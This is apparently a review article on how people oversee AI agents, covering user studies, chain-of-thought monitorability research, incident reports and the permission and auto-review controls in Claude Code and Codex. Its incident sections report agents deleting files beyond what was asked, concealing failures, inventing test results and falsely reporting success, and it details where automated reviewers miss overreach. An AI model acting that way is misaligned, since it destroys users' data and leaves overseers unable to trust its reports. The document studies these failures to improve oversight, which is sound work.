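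He et al. think the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant admitted to mostly leaving them alone because "they looked fine". A language model can produce a tidy numbered list whether or not the steps will work, so tidiness is poor evidence that they will. It may be better evidence when a person wrote the plan, since people who write careful plans have often thought them through.

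A flawless plan doesn't guarantee a correct result either. He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the agent had such a plan, and the result was wrong in 235. Nearly all of these failures occurred because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a usable action. With the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error that reading the plan more carefully would not have prevented.

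Involving people improved some results. Success on the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13% when people could edit the plan. On the Japan trip, it rose from 6% to 23% when people checked each action but left the plan alone. But people also damaged sound plans. On the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and the agent then ran it alone. Across all six tasks, the group that took part in both stages succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the group that took part in neither, which is not a meaningful difference.

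Participants found the work more demanding and were less confident about the stage they had worked on. They had not become better at recognising failures, though their lower confidence could easily be mistaken for healthy scepticism.

The results of this experiment may not generalise far. The three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier were also the three with flawed plans, so the experiment can't show whether higher stakes make people more careful. Participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. Current agents are also far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the failure rates are out of date. People may still find plausible errors hard to spot, since newer models write plans that look at least as convincing.

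Taking part in an AI system's work can also change trust for reasons unrelated to its performance. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked some people to correct the boxes a system had drawn around objects in photographs, and others only to say whether it had classified the objects correctly. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, although its accuracy was the same. Believing that it was learning from their corrections made no significant difference.

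This effect disappeared in two further experiments, in which people adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Participants also thought that the photograph system was getting worse over time and the text system was getting better, although the accuracy of both was constant. A user who repeatedly fixes an agent's spreadsheets might therefore come to underrate it, while one who adjusts the style of its emails might wrongly think it is improving.

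### Checking finished work

Users often want to leave an agent running and look at its work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that uses a web browser and shows a record of its steps. The research looked at a problem similar to that in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment and used newer models, but it did not repeat that experiment. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

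In the first study, participants used the agent's normal display, with descriptions of each action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Participants often found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

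Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Participants used each format on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of these differences. They also took longest with the checklist, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

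The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers were similar to what He and colleagues had found with plans. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart makes the overall approach easy to follow, but an agent can take a sensible approach and still misread a price. But people also disliked being unable to see the process at all, because some errors are visible only there. If an agent never opened the aquarium's official website, its price may be unreliable even if it copied the price correctly.

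For their last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running GPT-5, four with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Half the answers were wrong. People judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants.

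The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain came entirely from right answers, two of which people rejected with the old interface and none with the new one. The new interface therefore did not reduce over-reliance in this sample, but it did make people more confident when they missed an error. Their average confidence in those cases rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

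People who found an error did so somewhat faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though this too could be due to chance. If the saving is real, it shows a limit to the argument about the effort of checking, because making the record easier to search doesn't help much if people search the wrong part of it. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed a mistake elsewhere. They also had no easy way to tell whether the agent had overlooked a better source, since a record of an agent's actions contains little about what it missed.

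The list of assumptions was meant to help with this. For example, the aquarium charges local residents less, and the agent had assumed that the family lived elsewhere. A user can correct such an assumption in seconds if it is on the screen, but might never find it in the full record. However, the ticks on the checklist were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met would still get a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the false confidence.

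*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for programmers. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered questions about ten records of real coding sessions, shown either as ordinary terminal output or in a visual layout called VibeTrace. The results suggested that VibeTrace helped them understand the records and locate errors more accurately and quickly. It may matter that participants were told to examine the records closely, whereas an ordinary user has to decide whether to look at all.

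Ordinary users seem to do much less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. It also describes a study of four software engineers who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output.

### Telling people where an AI is weak

An AI system could tell people when it is likely to be wrong, instead of showing how it works. This would reduce how much they have to check. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 272 people in the United States, who used details such as age, job and education to judge whether somebody earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants had ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus.

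One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. The first of these saw only the predictions, and the second was also told the system's overall accuracy. The third saw how confident the system was in each prediction, and the fourth saw its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. To estimate accuracy for similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to sort cases by how likely the system was to get them wrong.

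The system was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that four had a confidence or accuracy figure below 80%, which was a useful warning, and four had a figure above 80%, which was misleading. The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI's prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

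| Information shown | AI right | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, but confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence in each prediction | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it somewhat more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, though the changes for wrong predictions could be due to chance. This raised their trust but didn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Information about individual predictions did help, as long as it was good. People were much less likely to follow a wrong prediction that came with a warning, but much more likely to follow one that came with misplaced confidence. These two effects roughly cancelled out across all eight wrong predictions, and most of the benefit came from people accepting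 more of the right ones.

Participants who saw confidence alongside the prediction got 82.5% of cases right, and those who saw accuracy for similar people got 81.5%, compared with 79% for those who saw only the prediction and 78% for those who worked alone. Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, feedback that users of agents often don't get.

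The value of such warnings depends on how well an AI system can identify its own mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents are not always better at this than older ones. An agent that is bad at spotting its mistakes could display a precise confidence figure beside every action and still lead people to check the wrong actions.

General warnings at the start appear to help less. In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues gave five groups of participants different introductions. One group saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The last group saw both kinds and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

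This last introduction had some inconsistent effects on people's judgements of individual cases, compared with seeing no examples. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. On average, the introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, while the particular set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31%.

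Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. That may be partly true, but much of the 31% could be a product of the measure. Suppose everybody gave every prediction a trust rating of 70%. Those who saw a set with 70% accuracy would appear perfectly calibrated, and those who saw a set with 50% accuracy would appear overtrusting, even though nobody had noticed how accurate the predictions were. The researchers found that the sets of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

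### What people question in real conversations

Most of these experiments asked people to judge an AI system's work, so they can't show how often people would do it unprompted. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify how users replied in 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. In about three-quarters of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of those cases and carried on without visible objection in the rest. Some users who didn't object may have checked elsewhere, but the records don't show whether anybody opened a link or looked something up.

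Nearly 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, while only 1.3% contained a written web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time and the saved records may have lost some links. But a phrase such as "according to the official notice" gives the reader a reason to trust an answer without making it easier to check.

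Expressions of uncertainty were only weakly associated with scrutiny. When an answer contained one, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support and 4% more likely to dispute the answer, compared with carrying on. In technical conversations, uncertainty was associated with more requests for support and fewer disputes, which may be what designers want. Visible reasoning had no consistent association with scrutiny. In one of the two collections of conversations, it was associated more with disputing an answer than with asking about it, and in the other the reverse was true.

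These are correlations, and they come from chats rather than from agents taking actions. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so they can't say whether users questioned the ones that deserved it. The content of an answer predicted the user's response poorly, and the topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it only a little better. Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers they could have checked.

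## Can users believe what an agent shows of its own work?

A user who doubts an agent's answer often has only the agent's own display to check it against, and that display can mislead. Suppose the student's agent reports that it used the notes from 12 March because they were the most recent, attached them to the email, and ran a script to tidy the folder. This report could be misleading in three ways, and it would look the same in each case. The agent may have used those notes because they came first in a list, so the stated reason is not what led to the action. It may have attached a different file, so the stated action is not what it did. Or the script may have run exactly as described but deleted last year's notes, so a true description leaves out the effect that matters.

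### Stated reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text affects the result, because everything a model writes affects what it writes next. But much of the model's computation never appears in the text, so the chain of thought can be incomplete or wrong about what decided the result.

To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' explanations could leave out such influences. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately James Chua and Owain Evans, ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length.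 These models mentioned the hints more often than older ones did, but still often left them out. OpenAI later modeled some of the tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* on this work.

Exam questions, however, are unlike most of an agent's work. A model can often answer one without writing anything, so its written reasoning may be largely optional. In a long task, it may have to write down intermediate results to use them later, and the text then contains more of what drives its actions. This gave some reason for optimism in 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, recommended more research on reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but warned that the method was imperfect and might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors caught more when they could read the reasoning than when they saw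 only the actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

"Monitorability" here means how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is roughly the definition in the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests models before their release.

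In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that cannot control this text cannot easily make it misleading. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some design changes also improved this ability. Models' control over their written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text produced by models. OpenAI concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

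AISI found similar results in its own tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the full account of those tests, reports that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

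OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies. These findings weaken the argument that a model has to write down whatever matters in a hard task, but they don't show that most written reasoning is false. An agent that could choose a flight without written reasoning may still write an accurate account of its choice.

This makes written reasoning more useful to a user when it reveals a problem. If an agent writes that it couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and will estimate it, the user has good reason to check the price. The user learns much less from reasoning that reveals no problems.

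Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward is based on mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the written reasoning and Y is the output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty after reading it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two files, so H(Y) is one bit. If its reasoning always names the file it then opens, reading the reasoning removes the whole bit.

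The training improved monitorability in three research models whose reasoning had become less informative. In models without that problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. However, an agent could earn the full reward by naming the right file and giving a false reason for opening it. Bakker and Anwar report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is some evidence against this, but predicting an action is still easier than explaining it.

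Many users never see the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI gave developers summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. Even if the reasoning was accurate, a summary can leave out the sentence that would have worried the user.

### Actions that differ from their descriptions

An agent's list of actions can be wrong too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) begins with a study of eight people supervising three existing agents. Each person did five tasks, such as planning a trip and filling an online shopping cart. The agents' most common error was listing a different action from the one they carried out. In the travel task, the activity list recorded a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

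One likely cause is how such agents use websites. The model receives a screenshot and produces mouse and keyboard instructions. "Click July 4th" may therefore describe the intended click, while the next screenshot shows where the click landed. This can happen without the agent being deceptive, but someone who read only the activity list couldn't tell that the trip started five days late.

People in the study usually began by comparing the final screenshot with what they wanted. If it looked wrong, they went back through the history to find the mistake. In 5 of the 40 trials, they failed to identify an error. Two of these involved hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake. For example, it chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, which involved a cooking game, people saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find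 the original error, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

We can therefore learn little from these five cases about how often people overlook a wrong date. Zhou and colleagues also don't report the number of mismatches, and eight participants would be too few to estimate a general rate. Their example is still useful because the error was easy to see in the screenshot but impossible to see in the list.

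Agents can also make errors when describing what a tool returned. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented tool outputs or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Relying on the plan would not have helped with the July booking, because a plan to select 4 July would have been correct.

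### True descriptions that hide the effect

Even an accurate description of an action may not help a person decide whether to allow it. The best evidence comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, most of them for programming. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no known harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

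In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex asked for permission by showing the code it had written, which checked that the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The prompt could have shown in one line that one word in one file would change, but the user had to work that out from the code. Codex also offered to stop asking for permission to use the command that edits files in place. Accepting the offer would probably have allowed later edits to other files as well.

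Short commands can be just as uninformative. The command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever is in the file setup.py, so a person who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what they have approved. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that builds a program from parts written by other people. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but if one of the parts contains hostile code, the command may read the user's login keys and change their settings, and the user and the agent may not find out.

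Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31, or about 11% of all reports, and some reports involved both problems. User review was the least common of the three causes, behind failures in the software around the model (218 reports) and the model's own mistakes (168).

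Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent and uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. This is plausible, but a collection of incident reports can't show how much of the problem comes from the prompts' content and how much from their frequency. If a user has turned prompts off, we can't know whether a clearer prompt would have stopped the damage.

The damage was often serious. Where the reports showed how much data was lost, 23% of cases involved total loss and another 17% partial loss. Where the reports showed whether users noticed the harm, they noticed it immediately in 83% of cases. That figure is probably too high for agents in general, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

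### Comparing the agent's account with other evidence

Since an agent's account can fail in all these ways, it helps to have evidence from elsewhere. Different kinds of evidence answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Its stated plan, reasons and assumptions | Errors and influences that don't appear in its text |
| A log that other software keeps | Which operations ran, with what inputs and results | Reasons, and effects the software doesn't track |
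| A preview or file difference | What will change, or what has changed | Copied information, and whether the user wants the change |
| A reading of the model's internal activity | Ideas the model used without writing them down | What happened outside the model |

The incident reports suggest that an agent's silence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised. In the other 11%, which Zhong and colleagues classify as lying, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

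So these agents failed to acknowledge the harm in 79% of cases. Suppose an agent damages files in 5% of its sessions, fails to acknowledge the damage 79% of the time, and never raises a false alarm. After a session with no warning, the probability of damage is

(0.05 × 0.79) ÷ (0.05 × 0.79 + 0.95) ≈ 0.04

When the agent gives no warning, the estimated risk falls only from 5% to 4%. The real risk could be lower than 4%, because people may be more likely to report an incident when the agent failed to warn them. But a user would still be unwise to rely on "task completed successfully" instead of opening the folder.

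A log is more independent if the agent can't alter it. Git, which many developers use to record changes to code, only partly meets this condition because it normally keeps its history in a folder that the agent can also change. It also covers only selected files within a project, while 42% of the harmful cases affected something outside the project. A developer might therefore see nothing wrong in the Git record even though the agent had damaged files elsewhere on the computer.

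Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS to record changes more completely. When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS makes the change in a separate layer and leaves the original alone. After each command, it shows the agent which files have changed, and the agent can return to an earlier version. At the end, the user sees a list of files that the agent has added, modified, deleted or renamed, and only the user can decide whether to make the changes permanent.

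In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden harmful effect, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8. This suggests that agents often fail to report damage because they lack information about it, and that a better record can improve the agent's own account. In the other three tasks, the changes looked consistent with the agent's goal. YoloFS kept them in a separate layer, so the user could still reject them, but the user might also think they looked reasonable. For example, a file difference shows that the agent deleted a folder of photographs, but not whether the user had another copy.

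A list of changed files also can't show that an agent has read a password or other secret, because reading a file doesn't change it. About 17% of the harmful cases involved leaked secrets, so YoloFS has to block access to sensitive files or ask the user before the agent reads them. YoloFS also covers only files, and no file system can retrieve an email after it is sent. A useful preview of the student's email would show the recipient, the full text and the attachment before the agent sends it.

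None of these records shows why the agent acted. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the model's internal activity. One of their tools, the Jacobian lens, estimates how activity partway through the model affects its later output, and turns this into a list of words that indicate which concepts are present. The estimate is an average over many texts, some of which add enough noise to distort it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into groups, gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings, and filters out spurious words. They report that it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

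Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey explains that this work has become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. But fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. AISI likewise concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Ordinary users mostly can't apply these tools, because companies with closed models don't give customers access to the internal activity.

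Better tools might show whether a hint influenced an answer, or why an agent chose one set of notes over another. They would help less with the July booking. If the model was trying to select 4 July, a perfect reading of its internal activity would show the right date, and the user would still need the screenshot to see that the trip began on the 9th.

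## What lies between approving every step and leaving the agent alone?

A user who checked a screenshot after every click would catch the wrong travel date, but could probably book the trip faster alone. Engineers were describing arrangements between these extremes long before today's agents existed. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. In the version that later became standard, the levels are roughly:

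1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
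10. It acts on its own and ignores the person.

A permission prompt puts an agent at level 5. The compromise at level 6 works only if the person is watching and has time to read what is about to happen. Levels 7 to 9 give the computer the same power to act and differ only in what the person finds out. An agent that erases a file and reports that nothing went wrong is in effect at level 9, even if its user thinks it is at level 7.

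### A separate level for each function

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) link this scale to a later model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The scale mostly describes deciding and acting, but machines also gather and analyse information. The 2000 model therefore gives each of these four functions its own level of automation.

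Automating the gathering and sorting of information affects people differently from automating decisions and actions. A person can still notice when a machine gathers or sorts information badly before anything happens, but may lose that chance if the machine also decides and acts. People who no longer make the decisions can also lose skill and awareness of the situation. Parasuraman and co-authors proposed judging the automation of each function first by its effects on human performance, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

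For the student's email, gathering means searching the folder, which the agent can do at level 7 or above. Analysing means working out what the notes leave unclear, and the agent can also do this alone if it shows the student the passage. Deciding what to tell the professor might be at level 4, where the agent offers one draft, or level 3, where it offers a few. Sending should probably be at level 5, as the students in the OpenClaw study wanted.

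An approval prompt that shows only a message's recipient and text won't reveal that the agent read the wrong notes. If the search is highly automated, the prompt should also show which notes the agent used.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The last column of this table comes mostly from the open problems the paper lists.

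| The user is | What the user does | Control the agent must offer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and asks for help with parts of it | It acts only when the user calls on it or approves | It makes a choice that depends on the user's preferences without recognising it as one |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and edits what the agent produces | Either side can hand work to the other, and both can see progress | The user gives the agent unsuitable tasks, or a handover goes badly |
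| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work | Ways to give detailed feedback, not just yes or no | The agent asks at a bad time, or asks about something the user doesn't know |
| Approver | Signs off important actions and supplies things like passwords | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | The user approves without reading, or the agent fails to recognise that an action is important |
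| Observer | Watches a log of the agent's activity | An emergency off switch | Small errors build up before the user notices |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between a consultant and an approver with an agent writing a report on the economic effects of AI. The agent might ask a user acting as a consultant what the report should be like, whereas with an approver it chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks for confirmation. Asking for confirmation is quicker, but a user who would have preferred something else may just say yes.

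Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from an agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. Current products partly support this. With a few keystrokes, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can switch the same model from asking about most actions to asking about very few.

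But the model's capability still limits the choice. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic doesn't offer this mode with older models such as Claude Opus 4.5. There may be commercial or technical reasons for this, but it is consistent with the idea that a model needs a minimum level of ability to work with less supervision.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy also measures capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent doesn't succeed often enough, the evaluator gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, and the agent's level depends on how much help it needed. If two agents had the same settings and never asked for anything, but one succeeded alone and the other only with advice, the test would place the first at the observer level and the second at the consultant level,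 even though their developers made the same design choice.

The claim is therefore more convincing about restricting an agent's freedom than about extending it. A developer can give an agent less freedom than it could handle, but giving it more doesn't make it able to handle it. Even restricted agents need some ability, since an agent that consults its user has to recognise when a question is worth asking.

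One level is also too simple for a whole agent. The student could reasonably be an observer while the agent searches the folder and an approver when it sends the email, but Liu and colleagues ask organisations to choose the level that fits their agent best.

### The controls in current products

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have some of the most detailed controls, and most of these controls would also suit agents that do other kinds of work.

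The most familiar middle option is the permission prompt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The looser "acceptEdits" setting lets it edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. Users might not guess from the name that the setting covers moving and deleting.

Plan approval comes earlier. In plan mode, Claude Code can read files and run commands to explore, but it normally can't edit the project until the user approves a written plan. The user can rewrite the plan or send it back. When approving it, the user also chooses whether to check each edit or let the agent continue with less supervision. The Plan-Then-Execute experiment showed that a good plan isn't enough reason to stop checking.

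Standing rules can allow a kind of action, forbid it, or make the agent ask every time. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies even when the user has turned prompts off. Rules that allow actions are harder to write well because they match the text of a command, not its effect. A rule that allows "npm test" lets the agent run a project's tests, but one that allows any command beginning with "python" lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

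Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some kind of command. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, though it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed all "python" commands. One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with no permission checks.

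Telling an agent "don't push" (don't upload changes to the shared copy of the code) is less dependable than writing a rule. In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer treats the instruction as a reason to block a push. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the instruction can disappear when it does.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach. OpenAI distinguishes this from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. Suppose the student's agent is in a sandbox that contains the notes folder and has no network access. It can't send the email, but it can still delete last year's notes. If the student allows network access so the agent can send the email, other information can get out too. Standing rules can narrow that access. OpenAI's internal network policy, for instance, allows Codex to reach expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar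 ones.

Users can also interrupt an agent while it is working. In a report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Interruption depends on the user noticing a problem in time, and it can cause problems of its own. If a user stops an agent halfway through renaming a thousand files, the folder may be harder to use than if the agent had finished.

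Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is most suitable when the user can undo it. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit most files in the project folder without review, partly because developers can inspect and reverse those edits with tools such as Git. That reasoning doesn't apply to files elsewhere on the computer.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode is meant to reduce approval fatigue by having an automated reviewer answer most permission prompts. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for many subscribers in August, after tests in which it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. By late November, it was the standard starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. When the agent proposes an action, the software goes through these steps:

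1. It applies the user's standing rules. However, it ignores permissions as broad as the "python" rule, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder. There are exceptions for some protected files, and the user gets a prompt the first time the agent tries to read something outside the project.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, which is a separate model, usually Claude Sonnet 5.
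4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the software gives the agent a reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to continue.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, a file of project instructions and the agent's earlier actions, except simple searches and file reads. It doesn't receive the results of those actions or what the agent wrote about them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that web pages and files may contain hostile instructions, and that an agent might argue that the user had already implied consent. It makes sense for the reviewer to judge an action without the agent's account of its work, since that account can be misleading.

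Anthropic also varied what the reviewer could see. The reviewer was worse at detecting overreach when it saw the agent's messages and the results of its actions. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage of hiding so much is that the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. With the student's email, it might detect that the agent was sending private material to somebody the student hadn't mentioned. But it probably wouldn't detect that the agent had used the wrong notes, because it never sees them and only checks whether the user authorised the action, not the quality of the work.

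The original design reviewed actions in two stages. The model first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, and then reasoned more carefully about anything it had flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real cases of overreach, it raised the share missed from about 7% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

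Auto mode's default rules block actions such as running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data elsewhere, changing a live service and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. Whether the user asked for an action also matters. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code), and it tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

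To permit a blocked action, the user has to be specific. For a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, the user must name the branch as well as the action. The permission normally covers one action. Some blocks, including those on sending secrets outside the organisation, stay in place whatever the user writes. To get past them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

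If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. If 0.4% of harmless actions trigger a block and these mistakes are independent, the probability that any three harmless actions in a row are all blocked is

0.004³ ≈ 0.00000006

or about 6 in 100 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest a persistent problem rather than bad luck. The agent may keep trying to do something it shouldn't, or the reviewer may lack information about the user's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual cause. The total of twenty is also hard to reach by chance, since it would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average.

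This safeguard is weaker when nobody is available to answer a prompt, such as during an automated overnight run. Claude Code originally ended the run when it reached either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so a user who turns it on to avoid trivial prompts may lose some useful questions too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

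### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in a version from May 2026, describes a similar feature in Codex. The reviewer in Codex checks only actions that need approval, mainly those that go beyond the sandbox. A command that deletes files in a folder the agent is allowed to write to normally runs without review, whereas Claude Code would usually send that command to its reviewer. Codex therefore relies more on the user having set the sandbox's boundaries correctly.

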